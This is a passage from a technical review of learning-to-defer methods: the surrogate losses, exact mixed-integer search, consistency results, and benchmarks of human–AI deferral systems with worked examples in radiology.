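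The guarantee no longer holds when $\alpha$ is below 1, because the second term again penalises the classifier on deferred cases. With the twelve cases, the minimiser is a perfect team only if $\alpha$ exceeds 29/30, or about 0.967. A search in steps of 0.1 would find the perfect team only at $\alpha=1$. With a small model, the search should therefore include 1 and a few values just below it.

### An exact search for the best linear team

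For small problems, one can minimise the number of training errors directly instead of using a surrogate. Mozannar and colleagues write the search for a linear classifier and a linear rejector as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi can handle fairly large programs of this kind.

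Let the labels be $y_i=\pm1$. The classifier has coefficients $w$ and the rejector has coefficients $v$. For each record $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers and $t_i$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The number of system errors is

$$\sum_i(1-r_i)\,t_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i].$$

The product $(1-r_i)t_i$ isn't linear, but for values of 0 and 1 it equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$. A new variable $e_i$ can take its place:

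$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad&\sum_i e_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]\\
\text{subject to}\quad&e_i\ge t_i-r_i,\qquad e_i\ge0,\\
&K t_i\ \ge\ \gamma-y_i\,w^\top x_i,\\
&\gamma r_i-K(1-r_i)\ \le\ v^\top x_i\ \le\ K r_i-\gamma(1-r_i),\\
&r_i,t_i\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $K$ is a large constant and $\gamma$ is a small positive one. The constraint on $w$ allows $t_i=0$ only if the classifier is right by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The constraint on $v$ makes $v^\top x_i$ at least $\gamma$ when the system defers and at most $-\gamma$ when it doesn't. If $\gamma$ were zero, the solver could set $v=0$ and choose every $r_i$ freely, but that $v$ would be useless for deciding when to defer on new cases. The paper's code uses $\gamma=0.00001$ and keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1.

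With 1,000 films and 30 features, the program has 2,000 yes/no variables, 1,060 continuous ones and 4,000 constraints. Running time rises with the number of records, which is the main limit. It also rises with the number of features until there are about as many features as records. Beyond that point, a team without training errors becomes easier to find. With more than two labels, the program needs one extra yes/no variable for each wrong label on each record, or 99,000 for 1,000 records with 100 labels.

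The search found teams with close to zero test error on the realizable synthetic data, as $L_{RS}$ did, and it did better than $L_{RS}$ on the noisy data. An exact search can overfit, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend carefully tuning a penalty on the size of the coefficients. They also bound how far the test error can exceed the training error, but the bound is far too loose to guard against overfitting. With 30 features, coefficients of at most 1 and a human who is wrong 15% of the time, it would take about 20 million records to guarantee a difference below 10 percentage points.

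The program's main practical advantage is that we can add limits on the system's behaviour. If the human can take at most a share $\beta$ of the cases, we add the constraint $\sum_i r_i/n\le\beta$. A surrogate with an adjustable threshold can meet the same limit if we change the threshold after training, but the classifier will have been trained for a different division of the work.

To equalise error rates between two groups of patients, the paper requires the average of $e_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]$ to be the same in both groups. This doesn't work as written. The constraints stop $e_i$ from being too low but not from being too high, so the solver can meet the requirement by recording errors that the system never makes. If the true error rates are 10% and 5%, it can raise the $e_i$ in the second group until both averages are 10%. Three more constraints prevent this:

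$$e_i\le t_i,\qquad e_i\le1-r_i,\qquad y_i\,w^\top x_i\le K(1-t_i)-\gamma t_i.$$

It also makes sense to allow a small difference between the groups' error rates. With 300 patients in one group and 700 in the other, the rates are exactly equal only if the error counts are in the ratio 3 to 7.

### A family of losses

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that $L_{RS}$ is Bayes-consistent. In 2024 Mao, Mohri and Zhong took up the question. They rewrote the deferral loss for any deferral cost $c$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is the action the model chooses, the cost on a record is

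$$c\,\mathbb{1}[a\neq y]+(1-c)\,\mathbb{1}[a\neq y\text{ and }a\neq\text{defer}].$$

A correct label makes both terms zero. A wrong label makes the sum $c+(1-c)=1$, and deferral leaves only $c$. Replacing each count with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the matching probability gives a family of surrogates:

$$L_\Psi=c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_{\text{defer}}).$$

If only errors matter, $c$ is 0 when the human is right and 1 otherwise, and $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives $L_{RS}$ apart from the factor of 2. Other choices are $\Psi(t)=1-t$ and $\Psi(t)=(1-t^s)/s$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, which lies between the other two. All of the resulting losses are realizable-consistent for classes that contain every multiple of their scores. The proof is the same as for $L_{RS}$, with $\Psi(2/3)$ replacing the limit used there.

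The rewriting also explains why $L_{CE}$ can have a consistency bound and still fail on realizable data. $L_{CE}$ was derived from a different form of the error, with one count for the true label, another for deferral, and a constant subtracted whenever the human is right. The constant is needed because even a perfect team can't make both counts zero when the human is right. But cross-entropy replaces only the counts, and the remaining loss on these records is at least 1.39, with the excess depending on the scores. In the consistency bound, this remaining loss enters the minimizability gap, which can stay positive even when a perfect team exists. The new form needs no constant, so a perfect team can bring every term to zero and the gap disappears.

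### Whether $L_{RS}$ is Bayes-consistent

Mao, Mohri and Zhong state that $L_{RS}$ is also Bayes-consistent when only errors matter, with a bound on the excess system error of $\sqrt{2t}$, where $t$ is the excess of the surrogate with $\Psi(t)=-\log t$. A small example contradicts this. On one kind of film, diagnosis 1 is true 60% of the time and diagnosis 2 is true 40% of the time, and the human always names diagnosis 1. The expected loss is

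$$-2\big[0.6\log(p_1+p_{\text{defer}})+0.4\log p_2\big].$$

The surrogate loss is lowest whenever $p_2=0.4$, however the other 0.6 is divided. If diagnosis 1 and deferral get 0.3 each, diagnosis 2 has the highest score. The system then names diagnosis 2 and errs on 60% of these films, although naming diagnosis 1 or deferring would give an error rate of 40%. Because the surrogate loss is at its minimum, the bound would require the excess error to be zero, but it is 20 percentage points. Gradient descent can reach this solution. If all three scores start equal, diagnosis 1 and deferral receive the same update at every step and stay equal.

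According to the published proof sketch, swapping the scores of the predicted label and the most probable label never raises the expected loss. Here the swap raises it from 1.35 to 1.39.

In this example the human is a fixed function of the film, as the theorem assumes. A human with information of their own causes a more serious problem. Suppose the film gives no hint which of two diagnoses is right, so the classifier can only guess, while the radiologist is right with probability $q$ on either diagnosis, for $q$ of at least one half. The single minimiser of $L_{RS}$ is then

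$$p_1=p_2=1-q,\qquad p_{\text{defer}}=2q-1.$$

At $q=0.6$, the model assigns probability 0.4 to each of the two classes and 0.2 to deferring, so it guesses and is right half the time, although the radiologist would be right 60% of the time. It defers only once $q$ reaches 2/3. At $q=0.6$, the probabilities that minimize $L_{CE}$ are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.375, so a model that minimizes this loss correctly defers.

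Lowering the deferral threshold only partly corrects this. At $q=0.6$ the deferral score is 0.69 below the label scores, so setting $\tau=-0.7$ would send these films to the radiologist. But the model would also defer films on which the better of two labels is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 75%, because the score difference for those films is only 0.49.

So $L_{RS}$ has the opposite weakness to $L_{CE}$. Minimizing it produces a perfect team if the model class contains one, but with noisy data it can lead to wrong decisions even when the model has unlimited capacity. Its lead in the noisy linear tests is evidence that the classifier's capacity mattered more there than this distortion.

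### The version with both guarantees

The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ avoids the problem. If only errors matter, the loss is

$$1-p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_{\text{defer}},$$

which is just the probability that the randomised team errs. With $\eta_k$ for the probability of label $k$, its expected value at $x$ is $1-\sum_k\eta_k p_k-q\,p_{\text{defer}}$. This is lowest when all the probability is on the action most likely to be right, whatever the human knows. On the films where the classifier can only guess, it puts everything on deferral as soon as $q$ exceeds one half.

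With $K+1$ actions, the chosen action has probability at least $1/(K+1)$. If that action is less accurate than the best one by some amount, the expected loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at least that amount divided by $K+1$, so the excess error is at most $K+1$ times the excess loss. This result of Mao, Mohri and Zhong holds for general costs, unlike their result for $L_{RS}$.

This version also handles a fixed penalty $c_0$ for each deferral without label smoothing. The loss becomes

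$$1-p_y-\big(\mathbb{1}[m=y]-c_0\big)\,p_{\text{defer}},$$

with no weight on the wrong labels. The weight on deferral is negative when the human is wrong, but this does no harm because a probability can't fall below zero. The minimiser defers when $q-c_0$ is at least the top label's probability, which is the optimal rule.

The disadvantage of $1-t$ is slow training. Suppose the human is wrong, there are 100 labels, and the true one has a probability of 0.01, as it might at the start of training. The slope of $-\log p_y$ in the true label's score is −0.99, but the slope of $1-p_y$ is only −0.0099, so training barely responds to the cases on which the model is most wrong. The intermediate choice, $s=0.7$, has a slope of −0.039, four times that of $1-p_y$, but it keeps some of the distortion, though less than $L_{RS}$. When the human always names the more probable of two labels, the less probable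 label can score higher if the more probable one has a probability below 0.67 with $L_{RS}$ or below 0.55 with $s=0.7$, but this never happens with $1-t$.

### Several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the family to $J$ experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. If only errors matter and $n$ of the experts are right on a record, their loss is

$$(1-n)\,\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\Psi\big(p_y+p_{\text{defer},j}\big).$$

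The first weight is negative when two or more experts are right. With $\Psi(t)=-\log t$, training could then lower the loss without limit by pushing the true label's probability to zero, so their theorem excludes the logarithm. With $\Psi(t)=1-t$ the formula simplifies to

$$1-p_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{\text{defer},j},$$

again the probability that a randomised team errs. Mao and colleagues prove that this version is both realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent. It doesn't need the condition on overlapping experts that PiCCE needs.

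Their theorem on realizable data also covers the intermediate choices of $\Psi$, but these have a flaw when more than one expert is right on the same case. With $s=0.7$, the loss is −0.33 if two experts are right and each gets half the probability, but 0 if one of them gets all of it. Suppose 90% of the cases are like this, and one available set of scores has a loss of −0.33 on them but errs on all the others, where the loss is at most 1.43. Its average loss is then at most about −0.15, so minimizing the loss can favor these scores over those of a perfect team whose loss stays near zero.

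For the experiment on realizable data, Mao and colleagues drew cases from a mixture of Gaussians and used a random linear rule to assign each case to the model or to one of two experts. Each expert was right only on the cases the rule gave them. Training with either $s=0.7$ or $\Psi(t)=1-t$ brought system accuracy to nearly 100% as the training set grew. Accuracy stayed far lower with the older losses of Verma and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues. Because the two experts were never right on the same case, the experiment doesn't test the situation that causes problems for $s=0.7$.

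They also trained a 16-layer network on photographs. One simulated expert knew the first 30% of the classes and another knew the next 30%. Each cell shows system accuracy and coverage as percentages.

| Data | Verma and colleagues | Mao and colleagues, earlier loss | $\Psi(t)=1-t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9 / 62.9 | 92.0 / 66.6 | 92.2 / 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 39.8 | 64.9 / 49.2 | 65.4 / 34.4 |
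| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9 / 64.7 | 95.8 / 78.9 | 96.1 / 27.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6 / 47.0 | 50.9 / 45.6 | 51.1 / 21.7 |

The new loss performs as well as the others or slightly better, but it defers much more. On the house numbers, it sent 73% of the images to the experts and gained 0.3 points over the earlier loss by Mao and colleagues, which sent 21%. We'd expect something like this from a loss that treats answering and deferring as equally good when both would be right. If an expert's time costs money, the loss should include the penalty $c_0$, even when it is small.

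### When the classifier is already trained

A hospital may have a classifier that is too expensive to retrain. It can then train only the rejector, and the theoretical guarantees depend on how the rejector's loss treats cases that both the classifier and the human get right.

In 2023 Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, proposed a loss for this second stage. For one human, with $r(x)$ now the deferral score minus the highest label score, its logistic version is

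$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)=y]\,\phi(-r)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\phi(r).$$

They proved it realizable-consistent only when deferral has a constant cost, whether or not the expert is right. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) repeats this condition. The guarantee is of little use for a human who makes mistakes. If each deferral has a fixed positive cost, the total cost can be zero only if the system never defers and the classifier is always right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong state in their 2024 paper that the guarantee doesn't hold when the cost is the expert's error.

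Three cases with a single feature show the reason. Only the classifier is right at $x=1$, only the human is right at $x=2$, and both are right at $x=3$. The rule $r(x)=2x-3$ makes no errors. Either choice is correct at $x=3$, but the loss there contains both $\phi(-r)$ and $\phi(r)$, and their sum is lowest at $r=0$. The linear rule with the lowest total loss has values of about −0.97, −0.20 and 0.56 at the three points. Its value at $x=2$ is negative, so it leaves that case to the classifier, which is wrong. The penalty at $x=3$ is the same kind that made $L_{CE}$ fail, but here it applies to the rejector.

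The repair by Mao and colleagues weights the errors instead of the correct answers:

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\phi(r)+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-r).$$

A case that both the classifier and the human get right now adds nothing to the loss, and scaling up the perfect rule brings the loss to zero. This is the rejector-training loss of Narasimhan and colleagues with $c_0=0$, so their method has the same guarantee. With the logistic $\phi$, the loss is also Bayes-consistent.

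With one classifier and one human, the guarantee needs no further conditions on which of them is right on which cases. With three or more decision makers, counting the classifier, it requires that at most one of them is right on any case. This condition fails if, for example, two radiologists both read an easy film correctly. In the experiments with three simulated experts, each expert knew a separate set of classes, and the new loss raised system accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

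In this setting, "realizable" means that some rejector makes no errors when paired with the classifier as it is. The twelve cases don't meet this condition if the classifier is an ordinary logistic regression, because both it and the human are wrong at $x=2$, and no second-stage loss can repair that.

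## Testing a trained system on human data

A low surrogate loss doesn't mean that a team makes fewer errors than the human alone or a team using a much simpler deferral rule. To check this, a hospital needs films that weren't used in training and that have both a true label and the radiologist's own reading.

### The test procedure

1. Split the records at random into training, validation and test sets, for example 70%, 10% and 20%.
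2. Train the deferral system. For the baselines, train the same network on the labels alone, and a second model that predicts whether the human is right.
3. Use the validation set to choose the stopping point, any weight such as $\alpha$, and the deferral threshold $\tau$. Give every method the same search.
4. On the test set, measure the accuracy of the human alone, the classifier alone, selective prediction, compare-confidence and the trained system. For every method that defers, also record the coverage, the classifier's accuracy on the cases it kept and the human's accuracy on the rest.
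5. Plot system accuracy against coverage for each of these methods.
6. Repeat everything with several random splits and report the spread.

Moving the threshold $\tau$ from its lowest value to its highest traces the curve for a loss with a deferral score. The curve starts at the human's accuracy at 0% coverage and ends at the classifier's at 100%. Deferring cases at random would give the straight line between these two points, so the curve's height above the line measures how well the system chooses which cases to defer. If the radiologist can read only 30% of the films, the methods should be compared at 70% coverage, even if one of them is most accurate at a different coverage.

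The highest point of a test curve overstates what the system will achieve, because the threshold at that point was chosen using the test answers. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *To Ask or Not to Ask* by setting the threshold for each coverage level on a separate calibration set.

### Counting the decisive cases

The test answers also show where a system loses accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 test cases:

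| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 700 | 120 |
| Classifier wrong | 130 | 50 |

Working alone, the human is right on 830 cases and the classifier on 820. Both are right on 700 cases and exactly one is right on 250, so the rejector's choice matters only for those 250. A system that is right on 880 cases has therefore sent 180 of the 250 to the right party. Sending every case to the human would get 130 of them right, so the system has gained 50 of the 120 extra correct answers that perfect routing could add.

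The system makes 120 errors. In 50 of them, neither the classifier nor the human was right, and the other 70 are routing mistakes. Suppose the system deferred 30 cases that only the classifier had right and kept 40 that only the human had right. Lowering the threshold would correct some of the 40, but the system would also defer more cases that only the classifier had right. If nearly all 70 mistakes were of one kind, the threshold would probably be wrong.

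The system usually can't reach the ceiling of 950 because the rejector has to choose between the classifier and the human before their answers can be checked. Suppose the rejector can't distinguish between 100 films. The classifier and the human are each right on 80 of them, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 64 films, exactly one on 32 and neither on 4. Choosing correctly every time would get 96 films right, but the system will get only 80 right on average, however the rejector divides them.

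Better routing can't help with the 50 cases that the classifier and the human both get wrong, but a different classifier can. The table is therefore worth making twice, once with the system's own classifier and once with the classifier trained alone. If joint training has adapted the classifier to the human, the system's table should have fewer cases that both get wrong, even if its classifier is worse overall.

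The same counts give the margin of error. The system and the human alone differ in correctness on 130 cases, of which the system gets 90 right and the human 40. The gain of 50 cases has a 95% margin of about 22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 test cases and the same proportions, the gain would be 10 cases with a margin of about 10. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. If two systems differ in correctness on 8% of cases, about 3,000 test cases are needed to distinguish a lead of one percentage point from chance.

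### The 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on five datasets with human answers: CIFAR-10H, hate speech, ImageNet-16H, chest X-rays and COMPAS. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion. COMPAS has 1,000 criminal defendants, with people's predictions of whether each would reoffend. The table gives system accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random splits. It leaves out differentiable triage and the mixture-of-experts loss, neither of which was the only method with the highest accuracy on any dataset. The loss $L_{RS}^{\alpha}$ is the realizable surrogate mixed with ordinary cross-entropy.

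| Data | $L_{RS}^{\alpha}$ | $L_{CE}$ | $L_{OvA}$ | Selective prediction | Compare-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
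| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| Average of the nine | 86.5 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.2 |

Selective prediction, which ignores the human's strengths, had the highest average. It beat $L_{CE}$ on eight of the nine tests and $L_{OvA}$ on six. The largest gap was at the highest noise level, where selective prediction reached 75.6%, $L_{OvA}$ 73.2% and $L_{CE}$ 70.7%. The realizable surrogate, $L_{RS}$, performed about as well as selective prediction but didn't beat it overall. On the synthetic data with linear models, in contrast, $L_{RS}$ was far ahead of both standard losses.

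Most of the other gaps are small. On COMPAS, $L_{OvA}$ led with 68.2%, but all seven methods were within 2 points of each other. On the X-rays, the methods in the table differ by at most 1.5 points. Mozannar and colleagues also tested two other X-ray findings, where no method produced a team that beat the human alone, and their own method learned to defer to the human on both.

Four of the seven methods, including two that did poorly on most other tests, had exactly 97.8% accuracy for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They may all have learned nearly the same simple rule, such as sending every film to the human. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare finding. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.21% of the training films for its version of this task showed a pneumothorax. If the test films were similar, a system that always answered "no" would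 be right on about 97% of them and miss every case. A hospital should therefore report missed findings and false alarms separately.

### How much the benchmark can support

The test sets are small. Each is a fifth of the data, which is 200 defendants for COMPAS and 240 photographs for each noise level of ImageNet-16H. An accuracy of 75% on 240 photographs has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. Averaging over five splits reduces this margin, but the splits reuse the same 1,200 photographs, and the paper reports no error margins for these results. At the highest noise level, the 4.9-point gap between selective prediction and $L_{CE}$ amounts to about 12 photographs per split.

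The methods also didn't get the same tuning. Mozannar and colleagues describe tuning the deferral threshold on validation data for only two of the methods in the table, selective prediction and $L_{RS}^{\alpha}$. These two methods took the first two places on four of the nine tests: hate speech and three of the four noise levels, including the highest.

This could explain much of the gap. At the highest noise level, each method used about 840 photographs to train only the last layer of a pretrained network. Probabilities learned from so few examples are often very inaccurate, and a tuned threshold can partly correct for that. The benchmark shows that using $L_{CE}$ or $L_{OvA}$ with the default threshold is risky, but it doesn't establish that training with either loss gives a worse system than selective prediction.

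For hate speech and the X-rays, the benchmark uses the consensus of several annotators as the true label and the answer of one of them, drawn at random, as the human's. This inflates the human's accuracy, because that annotator's answer also helped determine the true label. If three annotators guess at random between two labels and the majority becomes the "true" label, each annotator agrees with it 75% of the time. The tweets in the hate speech data have just three annotations each, so the effect there could be large.

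Drawing a random annotator for each case also produces a "human" who is a mixture of many people. One annotator may be good at recognising slang and another at recognising sarcasm, but these strengths average out in the mixture. If the human is about equally likely to be right on every case, selective prediction is already the best rule. Its good results may therefore reflect how the benchmark built its humans more than how well selective prediction would work with one particular radiologist.

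### The 2024 comparison and later tests

Mao, Mohri and Zhong repeated part of the benchmark in 2024 with the same model classes and training settings. Each cell gives system accuracy with its standard deviation over three runs, then coverage, both in per cent. The last two rows use losses from their own family.

| Loss | Hate speech | COMPAS | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$ | 91.6 ± 0.2 / 45 | 66.3 ± 0.5 / 55 | 96.3 ± 0.5 / 64 |
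| $L_{OvA}$ | 92.2 ± 0.1 / 59 | 66.3 ± 1.3 / 53 | 96.3 ± 0.5 / 68 |
| $L_{RS}$ | 91.8 ± 0.6 / 55 | 66.0 ± 2.3 / 70 | 96.6 ± 0.2 / 67 |
| $\Psi(t)=(1-t^{0.7})/0.7$ | 92.2 ± 0.5 / 58 | 66.2 ± 2.0 / 56 | 96.8 ± 0.3 / 77 |
| $\Psi(t)=1-t$ | 92.0 ± 0.3 / 53 | 66.8 ± 0.9 / 55 | 96.6 ± 0.1 / 77 |

Most gaps in accuracy are within the run-to-run spread. On COMPAS, $L_{OvA}$ was ahead in 2023 but now has the same accuracy as $L_{CE}$. On hate speech, $L_{OvA}$ was again 0.6 points ahead of $L_{CE}$, which is several times the spread. It also deferred fewer tweets (41% versus 55%). Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the 2023 comparison on hate speech also favored $L_{OvA}$.

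The losses differ more in coverage than in accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, classifiers trained with the two new losses answered about 77% of the images without deferring, compared with 64% for $L_{CE}$ and 68% for $L_{OvA}$, at similar or slightly higher accuracy. If human time is scarce, this difference matters more than half a point of accuracy. The advantage doesn't hold everywhere, since with several simulated experts, training with the $\Psi(t)=1-t$ loss led to more deferral than training with the competing losses.

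The 2024 comparison leaves out selective prediction and compare-confidence, so it can't show whether any of these losses is worth the trouble.

Recent work still relies heavily on CIFAR-10H. Montreuil and colleagues tested their loss on it, using up to 20 of its annotators as experts. With 20 annotators, their loss reached 96.1% accuracy and $L_{OvA}$ reached 95.6%, averaged over five draws of annotators. A competing loss reached about 95.0%, but its classifier contributed nothing, so all of that accuracy came from the annotators. A table without coverage or the human's own accuracy would not have shown this.

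*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) pools the CIFAR-10H annotations into three groups and draws each expert's answers from one group. It then adds noise so that each expert is knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. This noise creates the skill differences that the routing method is meant to find, so the experiment tests the algorithm but can't show whether real annotators differ that much.

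### When people know the cases are deferred

All these tests use answers that people gave before any system existed. Using those answers assumes that the same person would do equally well on the deferred cases if they saw only those cases, in a different mix from before, and were perhaps told that the model had deferred them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that telling people the AI had deferred, without showing its prediction, significantly improved their performance. Answers recorded without that message can therefore underestimate how well people will do in the deployed system. They can also overestimate it if deferral leaves people with a harder mix of cases.

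Pesenti and colleagues first checked how much deferral changes the mix of cases the human sees. On the X-rays, they set thresholds so that selective prediction, compare-confidence and the realizable surrogate each deferred about 10% of all films. At those thresholds, they deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of the films with a pneumothorax, respectively. This is reasonable if those films are the hard ones, but it gives the radiologist a much higher share of positive films than in ordinary work.

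The researchers then tested how the mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies affected 226 online participants, who each sorted 150 images into those two classes. They took the images from those that the system trained with the realizable surrogate had deferred, and removed unclear ones. One group saw equal numbers of both classes, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

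People were less accurate on whichever kind of galaxy was common in their group. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group, 62% where smooth galaxies were common and 79% where they were rare. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the other two.

The statistical analysis found no significant overall effect of the group ($p=0.735$), but a strong interaction between group and kind of galaxy ($p<0.001$). Both results make sense if the overall effect weights the two kinds about equally, because people's losses on the common kind then nearly cancel their gains on the rare kind. They don't cancel this way in a deferral system, because most of the cases it sends to people are of the common kind.

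If the system in the example with 1,000 cases defers 500 of them, a 10-point drop in the human's accuracy on those cases is enough to cancel the benefit of deferral. The system loses 50 correct answers and falls from 880 to 830, the number the human got right alone on the recorded answers.

Surprisingly, participants made more mistakes on the common kind, whereas people searching for rare targets, such as cancers in screening mammograms, tend to miss the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and started to doubt a long run of identical answers. In an exploratory analysis of the two uneven groups, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong the longer the run before it. The participants were not experts, and the researchers fixed the 90–10 mix, so the size of the effect for radiologists is unknown.

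A hospital can check this with a short live trial before relying on the system. Radiologists would read deferred films with the same mix of cases and the same message as in routine use, and the hospital would compare their accuracy with that of the recorded answers for similar films. If they are less accurate in the trial, the hospital could tell them what mix to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues propose, or add some ordinary films to the queue. These studies did not test either remedy.

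### When neither answer is enough

Deferral also assumes that only one party gives the final answer. Pugnana and colleagues give an example where this leaves half the information unused. Each of four labels corresponds to one combination of two yes/no facts. The model sees only one fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the human sees only the other, such as something the patient said. Each can narrow the answer to two labels and must then guess, so each is right half the time. No rejector that sees only the model's fact can do better than 50%, but anyone who knew both facts would always be right.

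Counting decisive cases doesn't reveal this problem. If the guesses are independent, both parties are right on a quarter of the cases, exactly one is right on half, and neither is right on the remaining quarter. Accuracy therefore appears to be capped at 75%, although combining the facts would give 100%.

Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second classifier that takes both $x$ and the human's input. A selector decides for each case whether to ask the human, and if it does, the second classifier gives the final answer. The human never sees the model's prediction, so this avoids the problem radiologists had in combining AI predictions with what they already knew.

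On about 4,400 chest X-rays, the method did no better than learning to defer when the human supplied only "healthy" or "not healthy". All the methods were barely more accurate than the human alone. When the second classifier instead received the share of physicians who saw each of four conditions, the method beat deferral by up to about 5 points at 10% coverage.

That comparison favours the new method, because the shares summarise the opinions of at least three physicians, while the deferral system got a single simulated answer drawn from those shares. Part of the gain may come from asking more people. The new method had to ask about at least 95% of the films to beat both the human alone and the model alone, so it would have saved the physicians little work.

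The idea still gives an easy extra baseline. The hospital can train a classifier that takes both the film and the radiologist's reading as input, then run it on the deferred films in the test set. If the classifier is clearly more accurate on those films than the radiologist, letting the radiologist decide them alone wastes information.

### Choosing a method

Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying compare-confidence first, because it is simple and often does well. They consider $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$ suitable for expressive models such as deep networks. They recommend the exact search for small datasets where linear models are adequate, and $L_{RS}$ more generally when accuracy is the goal, especially when the model is small.

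The results support the advice to start with a simple method. In the paper's own table, compare-confidence had a higher average than either standard loss, even though the paper describes no threshold search for it. Selective prediction did slightly better still and needs no model of the human, so it should be tried first. If compare-confidence doesn't beat selective prediction at equal coverage, the human's strengths may be too even, or too hard to predict from $x$, for any joint loss to help.

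The broad recommendation of $L_{RS}$ is harder to defend, because its clear wins are on synthetic data. $L_{RS}$ should help most with a fully linear model, but on COMPAS, the only real dataset in the benchmark with such a model, it did worse than $L_{OvA}$, selective prediction and compare-confidence. The 2024 comparison found no clear advantage for it either. It can also choose wrongly on noisy data. With a small model, it is still worth trying alongside the version with $\Psi(t)=1-t$, which doesn't have this fault.

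For a large network and one human, $L_{OvA}$ or the asymmetric softmax seems a better first choice than $L_{CE}$ among the joint losses, because systems trained with either usually deferred fewer cases at similar accuracy. If consultations have a price, threshold correction is the simplest way to account for it.

In results published so far on real data, the choice of loss has usually changed accuracy by less than a few points, and a badly set threshold can reduce accuracy by about as much.
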